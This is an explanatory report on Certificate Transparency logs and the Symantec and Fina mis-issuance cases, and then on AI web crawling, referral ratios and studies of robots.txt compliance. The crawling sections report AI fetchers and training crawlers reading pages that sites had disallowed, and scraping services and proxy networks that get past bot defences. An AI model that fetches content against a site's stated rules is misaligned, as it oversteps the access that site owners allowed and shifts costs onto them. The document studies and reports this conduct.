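CAs have little wish to publish their mistakes, but they can't sell certificates that Chrome rejects for not being logged. Separate programs called monitors look for mistakes by downloading every new log entry and searching it for names their users care about. Anyone may run a monitor, because RFC 6962 forbids log operators from setting conditions on reading or sharing the data.

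### How a log proves that it has not changed its records

A log operator could delete an embarrassing entry, perhaps as a favour to a CA. To make this detectable, logs store their entries in a Merkle tree, which is built from hashes. The hash function SHA-256 turns any input into 32 bytes, and in practice nobody can find two inputs that give the same result. The log hashes each certificate, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one value remains at the top. Here is a tree for seven certificates, adapted from the example in RFC 6962:

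```
              top
           /       \
         k           l
       /   \       /   \
      g     h     i     j
     / \   / \   / \    |
    a   b c   d e   f   |
    |   | |   | |   |   |
    1   2 3   4 5   6   7
```

Changing certificate 4 changes d, and therefore h, k and the top value. The log signs the top value each time it adds entries, so if it alters an old entry, its entries will no longer match the top values it has already signed.

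An inclusion proof shows that a certificate is in the tree. For certificate 4, the log supplies the hashes c, g and l. The checker hashes the certificate to get d, then combines c and d to get h, g and h to get k, and k and l to get the top value. If the top value matches the one the log signed, the certificate is in the tree.

A consistency proof shows that a log has only added entries. When this log held four certificates, its top value was k. A checker who kept k needs only one more value, l, from the log, because k and l together must produce the new top value. If the log had changed any of the first four certificates, k and l would not produce it.

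The proofs stay small because each step up the tree covers twice as many certificates. An inclusion proof for a log of 2³⁰ certificates (about 1.07 billion) contains 30 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 960 bytes. Doubling the log adds 32 bytes to the proof. A consistency proof for the original log needs at most 31 hashes, or 992 bytes. Without a tree, a checker would have to download a hash of every certificate, about 34 gigabytes.

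Browsers rely on the timestamp to open a page without waiting for an inclusion proof, and somebody can check afterwards whether the log kept its promise. The proofs alone do not catch a log that maintains two trees and shows one to the public and the other to a victim. Laurie and colleagues expected people to compare the signed top values they had received, since two conflicting ones would prove misconduct, but left the method to a later document. Eight years later Laurie, Messeri and Stradling (2021), in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (RFC 9162), still treated such methods as outside their scope and concluded that users must trust each log. Requiring timestamps from two logs reduces the risk, since an attacker would need both to cooperate.

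### Symantec's test certificates

On 14 September 2015, Symantec's Thawte brand signed a precertificate for google.com that Google had not requested. It was for an extended validation certificate, for which certificate authorities also check the applicant's legal identity. Chrome had required these certificates to be logged since January. Four days later, Somogyi and Eijdenberg (2015) announced in *Improved Digital Certificate Security* that Google had found the precertificate in the logs. It came from an internal Symantec test and was valid for one day, and they wrote that they had no reason to think it had put users at risk.

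Symantec dismissed three employees and reviewed more than 100,000 test certificates dating back to 1995. In its incident report, Symantec described the review as exhaustive, reported only two further instances and put the total at 23 certificates, covering five organisations. Google's staff then found several more using only the logs and, by Google's account, "a few minutes of work". Symantec looked again and on 12 October announced another 164 certificates for 76 domains, plus 2,458 for domains that nobody had ever registered. The industry's rules had allowed test certificates for unregistered names until April 2014, but Symantec kept issuing them after that.

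Outsiders searching the logs found what Symantec had missed, even though the logs held only some of its certificates and the company could search its own records. Google responded by requiring Symantec to log every certificate it issued from 1 June 2016.

On 19 January 2017 Andrew Ayer, an independent researcher, reported that he had searched the logs and found about 270 suspicious certificates from several CAs. Wilson's *Symantec*, a report on Mozilla's bug tracker, reproduces his reasoning. Some certificates were for example.com, whose owner confirmed to Ayer that it had not authorised them. Two covered eleven names from test.com to test11.com, most of which belonged to unrelated owners who were unlikely to have applied together. Others gave the applicant's organisation as "test" and its location as "test, Korea".

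Symantec traced 127 of the certificates to CrossCert, a Korean company that checked applicants and approved certificates on its behalf. According to *Symantec Response T* (Medin, 2017), the company's own account, Symantec's software had flagged the certificates, but CrossCert's managers had overridden the flags. The auditors had not caught them because CrossCert issued all 127 either before June 2012 or after June 2016, and the latest audit covered July 2015 to June 2016. Symantec also learned that the auditor had left some of CrossCert's work out of its sample to save money and had not disclosed this.

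Symantec and Google then disagreed about the scale of the problem. In March 2017 Google's Chrome team wrote that the original 127 certificates had grown to at least 30,000. In a statement reproduced in *Symantec deserves a certificate for shouting about Google*, Symantec called this untrue and put the number wrongly issued at "127 certificates – not 30,000". The two companies were counting different things. Mozilla's *CA/Symantec Issues* lists 127 confirmed cases, more than 10,000 certificates that CrossCert had approved, and more than 20,000 approved by Symantec's three other such partners.

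Symantec was right that nobody had shown the 30,000 certificates to be faulty, but nobody could show that they were sound either, because CrossCert had kept incomplete records of its checks and untrusted staff at another partner, Certsuperior, had been able to issue certificates. Mozilla thought the other partners had avoided CrossCert's errors by luck. Symantec shut down the partner programme and rechecked the certificates instead of revoking them all, arguing that mass revocation would disrupt customers without a clear security benefit. Ryan Sleevi of Google asked whether Symantec believed it could ignore rules it disagreed with.

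Mozilla was fairly careful with the evidence. It dropped two of its charges after hearing Symantec's answers and admitted that it had not objected to earlier audit reports that listed violations.

Removing Symantec was risky because of its size. It had issued more than 30% of valid certificates in January 2015, and its certificates accounted for 42% of the certificate checks Firefox made. Google first proposed to shorten the accepted lifetime of Symantec's certificates in steps, down to nine months. After four months of public argument, it settled on a simpler plan, described in Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017). Chrome would reject Symantec certificates issued before 1 June 2016 in April 2018, and all remaining certificates from Symantec's old systems in October 2018. Firefox adopted nearly the same dates.

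The June 2016 cut-off came from the logging requirement. Markham (2017), in *Final Decision by Google on Symantec*, explained that Symantec's practices had been much easier to inspect since then. Certificates that outsiders could examine therefore remained trusted six months longer than the rest.

The plan required an independent company to issue Symantec's certificates while Symantec rebuilt its systems. Symantec chose DigiCert and then decided to sell it the whole certificate business. In a press release, Symantec (2017) gave the price as about $950 million in cash and about 30% of DigiCert's shares. The sale closed on 31 October 2017. Symantec fared far better than DigiNotar because a buyer wanted its customers, and the slow schedule that protected those customers also gave the company time to sell.

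### Fina CA and 1.1.1.1

Ayer could report the certificates because he had checked the logs. Eight years later, a similar set of certificates stayed in the logs for a year and a half before anyone reported them.

Cloudflare runs a free DNS service at the IP address 1.1.1.1, and devices that look up names there over an encrypted connection check its certificate. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) lists twelve certificates for that address that the Croatian certificate authority Fina issued without permission between February 2024 and August 2025. Fina said it had entered the wrong addresses while testing its systems. It revoked nine of the twelve before anyone complained in public, five of them within 33 minutes, although revocation may just have been how it ended each test. One of the other three stayed valid for 103 days.

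Fina's certificates looked much like CrossCert's. They included names such as test1.hr, and at least one listed a fictional Zagreb company, TEST D.D., as the applicant. A search like Ayer's for "test" would have found it. Fewer people probably looked at Fina's certificates because Chrome, Apple, Mozilla and Android did not trust the CA. Microsoft did, so Windows users were potentially exposed.

Cloudflare was well placed to notice the certificates, since it operates logs and runs a monitor that warns customers about unauthorised certificates. But the monitor did not send alerts for certificates issued to IP addresses. Cloudflare also could not filter suspicious certificates well enough from the many it had ordered itself, and it had not switched on alerts for all its domains because they were so noisy. Even after the certificates appeared on the discussion site Hacker News on 1 September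 2025, its staff misfiled two reports sent to its bug bounty programme. They acted on 3 September, after a message to a public mailing list. Microsoft blocked the certificates about nine hours after Cloudflare contacted it, and Fina revoked the last of them the next morning.

Cloudflare found no evidence of misuse. An attacker would have needed Fina's private keys, which Fina told Cloudflare it had destroyed, and a way to intercept the victim's traffic. Cloudflare still called the discovery lucky, because most DNS programs do not require timestamps, so they could have accepted a certificate for 1.1.1.1 that never appeared in a log.

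In the cheating condition, the chance of detection q is now the product of two probabilities: that a bad certificate reaches a log, and that somebody reads the entry, recognises the problem and reports it. If the first is 95% and the second is 10%, q is 9.5%. Perfect logging would raise q only to 10%, while doubling the second probability would raise it to 19%. For browser certificates the first probability is already high, so better reading of the logs would raise q more than better logging.

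On his website, agwa.name, Ayer discusses a similar public log for software written in the Go language, where practically every entry is legitimate. A developer who gets an alert for each one will struggle to notice a single attack. Site owners can avoid this problem by keeping a list of the certificates they ordered and having a program report only logged certificates missing from it.

### Who pays for the logs and who reads them

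The logs are free to use, so their operators bear the cost. Most operators are companies with a stake in the system, including Google, Cloudflare and CAs such as DigiCert, which need working logs to sell certificates. Sectigo runs crt.sh, a free search site that Cloudflare's engineers used to investigate Fina, and APNIC's *Whose certificate is it anyway?* (2023) notes that companies also sell monitoring. The owner of a small site who neither pays for monitoring nor checks the logs depends on volunteers, or on a CA's rivals, to notice a certificate issued in the site's name.

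Some people read the logs for their own purposes. Ferry, Valadon and colleagues (2026), in *Private Key Leaks in the Wild*, matched 42,690 of 945,560 leaked private keys to certificates in Google's copies of the logs. On 26 September 2025, three weeks after the Fina episode, Cloudflare (2025) announced a public dashboard of certificate activity.

Log operators have more to store. A site that replaces its certificate only when it expires will need more than eight times as many under the 47-day limit of 2029 as under the old limit of 398 days, and quantum-resistant keys and signatures will make each entry larger. Some operators have moved to a cheaper design called a "static" log, which publishes its tree as ordinary files that any web cache can copy, whereas an RFC 6962 log computes an answer to each request. The mailing-list thread *reference code for validating Merkle consistency proofs*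 (2025) shows that developers had software for reading both by June 2025.

Browser makers decide which logs count. Apple and Google each publish a list, and a CA that wants its certificates to work everywhere has to use logs that both mark as usable. In *CAs are issuing broken certificates again* (agwa.name), Ayer complains that several CAs ignore a log's status or check only Google's list.

Engineers are also designing a new type of certificate that would merge logging with issuance. Each CA would keep a log of everything it issues, other organisations would check and co-sign that log, and every certificate would contain proof that it is in the log. A CA could then no longer issue a working certificate without logging it. Site owners would still have to check the log for certificates they had not requested, because the co-signers would check only that the CA ran its log correctly.

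## How AI crawling changed the bargain between sites and crawlers

A site knows a crawler only by the name it gives for itself, because requests for web pages are not signed. Certificates, by contrast, name the authority that signed them, so a researcher who finds a bad one in the public logs knows whom to ask about it. The lack of a signature on requests mattered little while most large crawlers belonged to search engines, which wanted sites to recognise them and sent visitors in return.

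AI companies fetch pages for three purposes. Training crawlers, such as OpenAI's GPTBot, collect the text that a model learns from. Search crawlers, such as OAI-SearchBot, build an index that an AI assistant searches to answer questions. User-triggered fetchers, such as ChatGPT-User, load a page when a person's question requires it. OpenAI and Anthropic use a different user agent for each purpose, so a site can allow one and refuse another.

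### Fewer visitors in return

In July 2025 Cloudflare, whose network sits in front of about a fifth of websites, began publishing a measure of how many visits sites get in return for being crawled. In *The crawl before the fall… of referrals*, Belson and Rhea define the crawl-to-referral ratio as the number of web pages a company's bots request, divided by the number of page visits that arrive from the company's own sites. Cloudflare counts those visits using the Referer header, in which a browser names the page where the person clicked.

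Suppose that in one month a company's training crawler requests 6,000 pages from a site, its search crawler 1,500 and its user-triggered fetcher 500. Twenty people reach the site through links in the company's web assistant, and another 20 through links in its phone app, which sends no Referer header. The published ratio of requests to referrals counts only the first 20 visitors, so it is 8,000 ÷ 20, or 400 to 1. Counting the app's users would make it 200 to 1. Also leaving out the training crawler, which cannot refer visitors, would make it 2,000 ÷ 40, or 50 to 1.

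The published ratios have changed a lot in little more than a year. PPC Land gives Cloudflare's figures for July 2025, and SEOmator's *GEO Data Report, October 2026* (2026) gives them for 2026.

| Pages crawled per visitor sent | July 2025 | January 2026 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.4 | 3.7 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| OpenAI | 1,091 | 1,308 | 255 | 782 |
| Anthropic | 38,065 | 47,778 | 1,913 | 484 |
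| Perplexity | 195 | 111 | 295 | 4,049 |

Anthropic's ratio of pages crawled to visitors referred fell about 99-fold between January and October 2026, which SEOmator attributes to Claude showing more links that people click. Perplexity's ratio rose because its crawling grew much faster than its referrals. Mistral crawled 22 pages per visitor it referred in January, and from August on it sent no measurable visitors.

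The October rise in OpenAI's crawl-to-referral ratio is mostly an artefact. SEOmator could identify visits from ChatGPT to its own website by a tag in the link as well as by the Referer header. The share of these visits with the header fell from about half to almost none within two weeks, while total visits from ChatGPT rose 48% between September and October. Search Engine Journal found seven different ratios for Anthropic, from 2,237 to 70,900, including two reported for the same month. All seven were published within about 13 months and credited to Cloudflare.

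These problems make any single ratio unreliable, but they are too small to explain the gap between Google and the AI companies. Even if half of all clicks from ChatGPT went uncounted in July 2026, OpenAI would still have crawled about 128 pages for each visitor it sent, compared with Google's 3.8.

TollBit, a company that sells bot monitoring and content licensing to publishers, found much the same from the publishers' side. Its latest referral figures, reported in Digiday's *In Graphic Detail*, run to the end of 2025. The click-through rate from AI tools fell from 0.8% in the second quarter of that year to 0.27% in the fourth. On sites with AI licensing deals, it fell from 8.8% in the first quarter to 1.33% in the fourth. AI tools supplied about 0.12% of publishers' referrals and Google about 80%, or roughly 678 visitors from Google for each one from an AI application.

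Cloudflare and TollBit both sell remedies for the imbalance they measure, but an AI company that disputes their figures could publish its own count of the clicks it sends to sites.

Google's side of the bargain is harder to judge because Cloudflare's figures conflict. Its chief executive, Matthew Prince, said in May 2025 that Google had crawled two pages for every visitor it sent to sites a decade earlier and now crawled 15. Cloudflare's published series put the ratio at 5.4 two months later, and the company has never reconciled the two figures. According to Cloudflare's *The crawl-to-click gap*, Google's referrals to news sites were about 9% lower in March 2025 than in January. Google also uses its main crawler for both search and AI features, so a site can't block it to avoid the AI features without also losing search.

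### Pages that are worth more to the crawler

Early robots.txt files barred pages that search engine operators seldom wanted, but AI developers want the articles themselves. In October 2026, nearly three-quarters of AI bots' requests on Cloudflare's network were for ordinary web pages, and under a tenth were for images and scripts.

Licences give some idea of what those pages are worth. Deck (2026), in *The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots*, puts OpenAI's deal with News Corp, the Journal's parent company, at more than $250 million. Part of that price presumably buys protection from a lawsuit, since News Corp's chief executive, Robert Thomson, says his company will sue AI companies that won't pay. A developer that takes a large publisher's archive without a licence may still save many millions of dollars. The gain g in the cheating condition used to be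 close to zero and is now large.

The loss l has changed too. A search engine must keep recrawling sites because a year-old index is nearly useless, so it keeps losing out for as long as a site blocks it. A company that has collected a site's archive for training keeps its copy even if the site later blocks it. But Anthony Katsur, who heads the advertising standards body IAB Tech Lab, told publishers in January 2026 that it was "never too late to block" because AI companies would return for fresh material, according to Press Gazette.

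He is probably right about news but much less so about old reference works. Crawling for AI search rose from 2.6% of AI bots' requests in January 2026 to 11.6% in October, and search crawlers need ongoing access to sites. Training still accounted for 43.8% of requests.

### What crawling costs the host

A popular page takes few resources to serve because servers close to readers keep copies of it. A crawler that works through a whole site also requests pages that nobody has opened for months, which the host has to fetch from its central servers or generate again. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported in April 2025 that bots made up about 35% of its page views but at least 65% of its most resource-intensive traffic. Its bandwidth for downloads of images, video and other media had grown by 50% since January 2024, mainly because programs were collecting openly licensed pictures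 for AI models.

Open-source projects have a similar problem with their code archives, where a server may generate a separate page for every past change to every file. Drew DeVault, the founder of the code-hosting service SourceHut, wrote in March 2025 that dealing with aggressive AI crawlers took between 20% and 100% of his working time in any given week. The same month, the GNOME project, which makes desktop software for Linux, made visitors' computers solve a small puzzle before they could access its code server. Of about 81,000 requests in two and a half hours, 3% passed. Some of the failures may have been people with unusual browsers, but surely not most of them.

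Libraries and archives reported the same in two surveys that year. In one, by the Confederation of Open Access Repositories, more than 90% of the 66 research-paper repositories that answered had encountered aggressive bots, usually more than once a week. In the other, by the GLAM-E Lab, which studies digital collections, 39 of the 43 museums, libraries and archives that answered had seen a recent increase in traffic, and 27 of the 39 blamed bots gathering training data. Institutions with a bot problem were more likely to answer, so neither survey measures how common the problem is.

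Many of these hosts give their material away and would be glad for others to use it. They complain, as Koster did in 1993, that robots fetch too much too fast.

Crawling also burdens commercial sites. Dataconomy (2025) repeats a developer's report that crawling by Anthropic's and OpenAI's bots had doubled a client's cloud-computing bill. PatronView, a database of charitable donors, blocked Amazon's crawler after recording about 117,000 requests a day. TechRadar's *Meta’s AI bots drain publisher pockets with 9 billion Q2 2026 requests* cites DataDome, a seller of bot protection, which found that traffic from Meta's AI bots had grown more than 163% from the previous quarter and that the bots sent no visitors back.

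Much of this expense doesn't benefit crawler operators either. Cloudflare says more than half of the crawling by bots it considers legitimate re-fetches pages that have not changed since the last visit. Operators have little reason to fix this because the host bears part of the cost.

Estimates of AI bots' share of web traffic vary with who counts and what they count. Benjamin (2026), in *AI bots now account for 13% of all web traffic*, reports that the data company 51Degrees analyzed more than 3 billion visits and found that the share rose from 8% to 13% in a year. Cloudflare put the share at 6.3% of requests in October 2026, plus 4.0% for crawlers such as Google's that serve both search and AI. Both counts miss bots that pass for human visitors.

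### Crawlers that sites cannot recognise

A site can write a robots.txt rule for a specific crawler only if it knows the crawler's name. Known Agents, a company that keeps a database of bots, lists more than 2,000 related to AI, and most English-language news publishers restrict only a fraction of them. According to Search Engine Journal, when the magazine publisher People Inc. switched from listing the bots it blocked to listing the bots it allowed, the number of user agents it blocked rose from about 2,100 to more than 30,000.

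Other crawlers never give a name that a site could list. TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* describes outsourced crawlers such as Firecrawl, Apify and Zyte, which fetch a page when an AI agent sends them its address and return the text. These companies also sell the ability to get past defences against bots. Many use headless browsers, which are ordinary web browsers that a program operates without a screen. TollBit says developers turned to them partly because so many publishers had begun to control access. Browsers with a built-in AI assistant, such as Perplexity's Comet, look to a site like any other visitor.

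Scrapers can also rent proxy networks, which route each request through a different internet connection, often a home connection. DeVault found that the crawlers troubling SourceHut used tens of thousands of addresses, mostly residential, and that each address made no more than one request in any period he tried to measure. Administrators therefore can't find these crawlers by looking for a machine that makes too many requests.

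These services let an AI company keep its own promises and get the pages anyway. A developer can truthfully announce that its crawler obeys robots.txt while buying search results or page text from a supplier that ignores the file. A site owner who checks the logs will see a crawler under the developer's name that obeys the file, and some unexplained visits that look human. In the cheating condition, q is now very low, because nobody can connect the offence with the company that profits from it.

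Reddit tried to show that connection by setting a trap. In a lawsuit it filed in October 2025 against Perplexity and three scraping companies, it said it had published a test post that only Google's crawler could reach, and that Perplexity's answers contained the text within hours. If that is true, somebody had taken the post from Google's search results. Few sites could set such a trap and pay lawyers to act on the result. Benjamin describes the use of third parties as a "hands off" way for AI companies to get data, but there is little public evidence about how many companies use them, and much of it comes from companies that sell protection against scraping.

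A developer can also use pages that somebody else collected years ago. Common Crawl, a non-profit, has crawled the web since the late 2000s and gives its collection away, originally for research. Developers have trained many language models on it. Its crawler, CCBot, has its own user agent and follows robots.txt, so a site can block it, but this only stops future collection. A publisher that blocked GPTBot in 2023 but had never thought about CCBot had probably already supplied Common Crawl with years of articles.

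The same fear has led publishers to restrict the Internet Archive. They worry about who will read the copies it makes public. Nieman Lab reported in May 2026 that more than 340 local news outlets were limiting the Archive's access.

### When a person asks for the page

AI companies have disagreed more openly over whether user-triggered fetchers should follow robots.txt. On 9 December 2025 OpenAI removed the statement that ChatGPT-User complies with robots.txt from its documentation. OpenAI now says that because a user initiates these visits, the file's rules may not apply. Perplexity says that its Perplexity-User generally ignores the file for the same reason. On 20 March 2026 Google added Google-Agent to its list of user-triggered fetchers, which it says generally ignore the file. Anthropic, by contrast, stated in February 2026 that all three of its bots, including Claude-User, respect robots.txt.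 These dates come from PPC Land (2026).

The argument for the exemption starts with the claim that robots.txt was meant for crawlers. Koster's 1994 text described robots as programs that retrieve many pages by following links. Web browsers have never consulted robots.txt, although they too are programs that fetch pages for people. If a person may open a page in a browser, the argument goes, an assistant may open it on that person's behalf. Fetching a page to answer one question also puts much less load on a server than crawling the whole site. For that reason, eBay wanted Bidder's Edge in 1999 to search its site only when a user asked.

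Publishers object that people who read an assistant's answer never visit the site it came from, so they don't see its advertisements or invitation to subscribe. Several record shops blocked BargainFinder in 1995 over much the same problem, although it too fetched pages only when a customer asked. The number of fetches is also a concern, since Cloudflare found that crawling in response to users' actions grew more than 15-fold during 2025. A company could describe almost any crawl as something a user wanted.

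Each side has a good point about one kind of request, and OpenAI's exemption covers both kinds. When someone pastes an address into ChatGPT and asks for a summary, they have chosen the page, and the assistant is doing roughly what a browser does. But when someone asks which washing machine to buy, OpenAI's software decides which sites to open and how many, as a search engine would, so the comparison with a browser is weak.

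Anthropic's policy shows that an assistant can work without the exemption, but it puts Claude at a disadvantage whenever a rival reads a page that Claude may not. The disadvantage has been small so far, at least in Europe, where TollBit found that 9% of websites disallowed Claude-User in the first half of 2026, compared with 26% in North America. If the share of sites disallowing Claude-User keeps growing while OpenAI, Google and Perplexity ignore the same rules, Anthropic will find its policy harder to justify.

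OpenAI's exemption is not quite cheating, because the company, like the Internet Archive in 2017, said what it would do and why, so no one has to detect it. But every other company also learns from the announcement that the rule no longer binds a large competitor, which in Bicchieri's theory is how a norm unravels. Published exemptions also make compliance harder to measure. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT’s Fetch Bot* notes that TollBit counts every request for a disallowed page as a bypass, whatever the operator's documentation says.

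Site owners who want nothing to do with ChatGPT can lose visibility without stopping its fetches. OpenAI honours rules against OAI-SearchBot, and a site that sets one can appear in ChatGPT's search answers only as a bare link. If the site also disallows ChatGPT-User, that agent may still fetch its pages.

### From naming unwanted bots to listing welcome ones

Large numbers of sites began to write rules against AI crawlers in 2023, the year OpenAI published GPTBot's name. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) audited the robots.txt files and terms of service of about 14,000 web domains whose pages had gone into widely used training collections. Within a year, robots.txt rules had fully closed off about 5% of the text in C4, a large collection drawn from Common Crawl, and about 28% of the text from its best-maintained and most important sources. *AI Bots and Robots.txt* (Calvano, 2025)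 found AI crawlers named in the robots.txt files of more than 560,000 sites, though Calvano suspected that some hosting platforms had added the lines automatically.

Surveys in 2026 give very different figures because they cover different sites. Andrews, in *Four in 10 sites block AI bots with robots.txt*, reports on 11,100 of the world's most popular sites for Zyte, a scraping company. Of these, 12.7% barred at least one AI crawler by name, as did 64% of the newspapers. Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO*, read the robots.txt files of 569 young software companies in October. Only 3.2% barred a training crawler and 0.5% a search crawler, since start-ups want their websites to attract attention.

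The "four in 10" in Andrews's title includes another 27.2% of sites that bar all robots without naming any, and that share is doubtful. Thunderbit read 7,248 files from the 10,000 busiest sites and found that 20.3% blocked at least one AI crawler and 17.0% had a rule written specifically for AI, which leaves about 3% for blanket rules. The two surveys roughly agree on deliberate blocks but differ widely on blanket rules. Andrews also points out that an old rule against all robots may have nothing to do with AI.

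Sites that write rules for AI tend to favor the crawlers that might send visitors. In Cloudflare's scan of 4,367 files on 26 October 2026, 639 barred GPTBot and 363 expressly allowed it, while 292 barred OAI-SearchBot and 332 allowed it. Owners seem to know less about how many visitors each company sends. PerplexityBot had the worst measurable ratio that month, yet nearly as many files allowed it (360) as barred it (375). Mistral's fetcher was not even among the 40 user agents that files barred most often.

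Some publishers have stopped trying to keep up with new names. In May 2026 Dow Jones, which publishes The Wall Street Journal, Barron's and MarketWatch, changed the files on all its consumer news sites so that they bar every bot they do not list. A short version of such a file looks like this:

```
User-agent: Googlebot
User-agent: OAI-SearchBot
Allow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /
```

Such a file also bars crawlers that do not exist yet. The Journal's file allows more than 60 named crawlers, including three OpenAI bots covered by a licence. Nolly Evans, the chief development officer of Dow Jones, told Deck that "the old norms are no longer working" and that the new file is a signal to outsiders to negotiate. Reuters, Time and The Atlantic have made similar changes, but Known Agents found that only about 2% of 1,000 leading English-language publishers barred all bots by default.

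These publishers know that a scraper can ignore the file. In Digiday's *Reuters and Time adopt bot-blocking whitelists to rein in AI crawlers*, Alphonse Hardel of Reuters called it non-binding but thought it strengthened the message "if you want this, let's have a conversation". Publishers now use the file as an opening position in negotiations, but it doesn't always match the deals that follow. FT Strategies found in July 2026 that El País barred PerplexityBot even though the newspaper's owner had a partnership with Perplexity.

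Publishers that block AI crawlers may also lose readers. Researchers at Rutgers Business School and the Wharton School found that news publishers who blocked them lost about 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks. They thought this was mainly because AI answers mentioned those publishers less. An earlier version of the study estimated that large publishers lost 23% of monthly visits, so the estimate is not very stable. Reuters says its change did not reduce its traffic and lowered what it spends on serving bots.

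Allowlists also weaken the punishment that once backed robots.txt. A search engine that ignored a rule about one directory risked losing access to the rest of the site. A crawler already barred from a whole site has no more access to lose there if it is caught disobeying. The remaining reasons to comply are the threat to the company's other bots, the chance of a licence, and the risk of a lawsuit or joint action by many sites. Katsur has urged publishers to "link arms" and block AI bots at the same time, even if only for 72 hours.

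The new default most harms little-known crawlers that follow the rules. A student's research robot or a new search engine that obeys the Journal's file gets nothing, while a scraper that pretends to be a person can read whatever the site shows to people.

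## How often AI crawlers obey robots.txt

A site owner who bars a crawler can check the server's logs to see whether it came anyway. In 2025, three university groups published systematic tests of this kind on AI crawlers, and several companies that sell services to website owners published counts. The results range from almost perfect compliance to widespread violations, and much of the disagreement comes from differences in what they counted.

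### Three increasingly strict files

*Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (Kim, Bock and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 3.9 million requests to 36 Duke University websites. The logs cover 40 days in February and March 2025 and include 130 bots that gave a recognisable name.

The study also tested four versions of robots.txt on one busy site, each for two weeks. The ordinary version disallowed only three paths. The next included an instruction for every bot to wait 30 seconds between requests, which is common but not part of RFC 9309. Another allowed most bots to crawl only one directory, and the strictest disallowed the whole site for most bots. The last two exempted eight bots, including Googlebot and Bing's crawler.

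Kim and colleagues measured compliance with each rule differently. For the delay, they took the share of gaps between a visitor's requests that lasted at least 30 seconds, and gave a visitor that made only one request a perfect score. For the rule limiting bots to a single directory, they took the share of a bot's requests that went to that directory or to robots.txt. Under the full ban, a bot was allowed to fetch only robots.txt, so its score was the share of its requests for that file.

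| Type of bot | 30-second delay | One directory only | Full ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistants | 91% | 13% | 100% |
| AI training crawlers | 56% | 35% | 77% |
| AI search crawlers | 90% | 67% | 35% |
| Search engine crawlers | 78% | 37% | 19% |
| Crawlers for search marketing tools | 65% | 83% | 64% |
| Headless browsers | 4% | 28% | 1% |
| Average for all types | 62% | 31% | 26% |

Kim and colleagues conclude that bots comply less as the rules get stricter. Their averages fit that conclusion but come from three different scales. The 30-second delay was also easy to satisfy, because many bots already waited that long between requests under the ordinary robots.txt file. ClaudeBot, Amazonbot and PerplexityBot did not change their pace significantly when the delay was introduced. AI assistants and training crawlers scored best under the full ban, the strictest rule.

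The averages also hide large differences between crawlers of the same type. Under the full ban, OpenAI's GPTBot and Anthropic's ClaudeBot both scored 100%, while Bytespider, the training crawler of TikTok's owner ByteDance, scored 3%. Among the AI search crawlers, Amazonbot scored 100%, PerplexityBot 20% and Applebot 4%. The row for AI assistants matches ChatGPT-User's scores exactly, so it describes only that bot.

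Applebot's score is probably unfair. Under Apple's published policy, Applebot follows a site's rules for Googlebot unless the site names Applebot. Duke's strict files let Googlebot in almost everywhere, so by that policy Applebot had permission too. Yandex's crawler scored 36% under the full ban, although the file exempted it. The low average for search engines may therefore include other crawlers that broke no rules.

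During the full ban, 15 of 47 bots did not request robots.txt. Fewer than 40% of the AI assistants and AI search crawlers fetched the file at least once a week. A missing request doesn't prove that a bot ignored the rules, because RFC 9309 lets a crawler keep a copy and a company may share one copy among several bots. But when bots rarely request the file, site owners may wait a long time for a change to take effect.

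### Whole-site bans and partial ones

Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, avoided some of these complications by building two small websites to see which bots visited. One site's robots.txt barred all crawlers with an asterisk, and the other's barred AI crawlers by name. Between September 2024 and March 2025, nine AI crawlers visited unprompted. Seven obeyed the file: GPTBot, OAI-SearchBot, ClaudeBot, Amazonbot, Applebot, Meta-ExternalAgent and Common Crawl's CCBot. Bytespider read the file and fetched the pages anyway. ChatGPT-User visited once without reading the file, although nobody on the team had asked ChatGPT to visit.

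Neither site made an exception for Googlebot, so Applebot's good behaviour there supports the explanation for its poor score at Duke.

In November 2024 the same team asked AI assistants to open pages on the two sites. The assistants built into ChatGPT and Meta's AI products read robots.txt and did not open the pages. The team then tried the 5,000 most popular add-on apps for ChatGPT. Those that could open web pages used 23 crawlers run by other companies. One of the 23 obeyed robots.txt, and 20 never requested it. A user refused by ChatGPT could therefore often get the same page through an add-on.

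In March 2025, Cui, Zha and colleagues tested ChatGPT on their own server for *The Odyssey of robots.txt Governance*. Their robots.txt file disallowed only one directory, and they asked ChatGPT to summarise a page in it. ChatGPT-User requested robots.txt and then the disallowed page within the same second.

The difference between full and partial bans explains the apparent contradiction in these results. ChatGPT-User obeyed full bans at Duke and in the November 2024 test, but it scored 13% when Duke closed everything except one directory, and it broke Cui and colleagues' rule about a single directory. At Duke, GPTBot scored 31% under the partial rule and 100% under the full ban, while ClaudeBot scored 100% under both. OpenAI's software may at that time have checked for full bans and ignored finer rules. Old copies of the file could explain some of the violations at Duke, but not the one Cui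 and colleagues found, because the bot had just fetched the current version.

Cui and colleagues also collected 582,281 robots.txt files in April 2024 from the million most popular domains, and found that 42,930 named at least one of 18 bots linked to language models. In 74 files, including weather.com's, the owner had mistakenly written "Disallow: *" where the standard requires "Disallow: /". Common software reads that as permission to fetch everything, so a crawler can obey the file and still fetch pages the owner meant to block.

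To see whether developers had trained on forbidden pages, Cui and colleagues gave language models a sentence from an article on a site that barred the relevant bots and asked for the next one. Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro came close to the original in 112 of 1,796 cases, Claude 3 Haiku in 95 and GPT-4o mini in 65. But the prompts for these models listed words that the next sentence had to contain, which makes a close match much easier. The sentences also dated from before 10 May 2023, about three months before OpenAI announced GPTBot. A developer could have collected them before site owners had a bot name to block, or obtained them from Common Crawl, which 1,583 of the sites in the collection allowed on every page while banning GPTBot entirely.

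Their other large test has a similar weakness. They asked ChatGPT for current prices and chart positions from five sites that barred ChatGPT-User, and it got 36% to 60% of them right, depending on the site. Some of those correct answers could have come from other websites with the same information.

### Cloudflare's test of Perplexity

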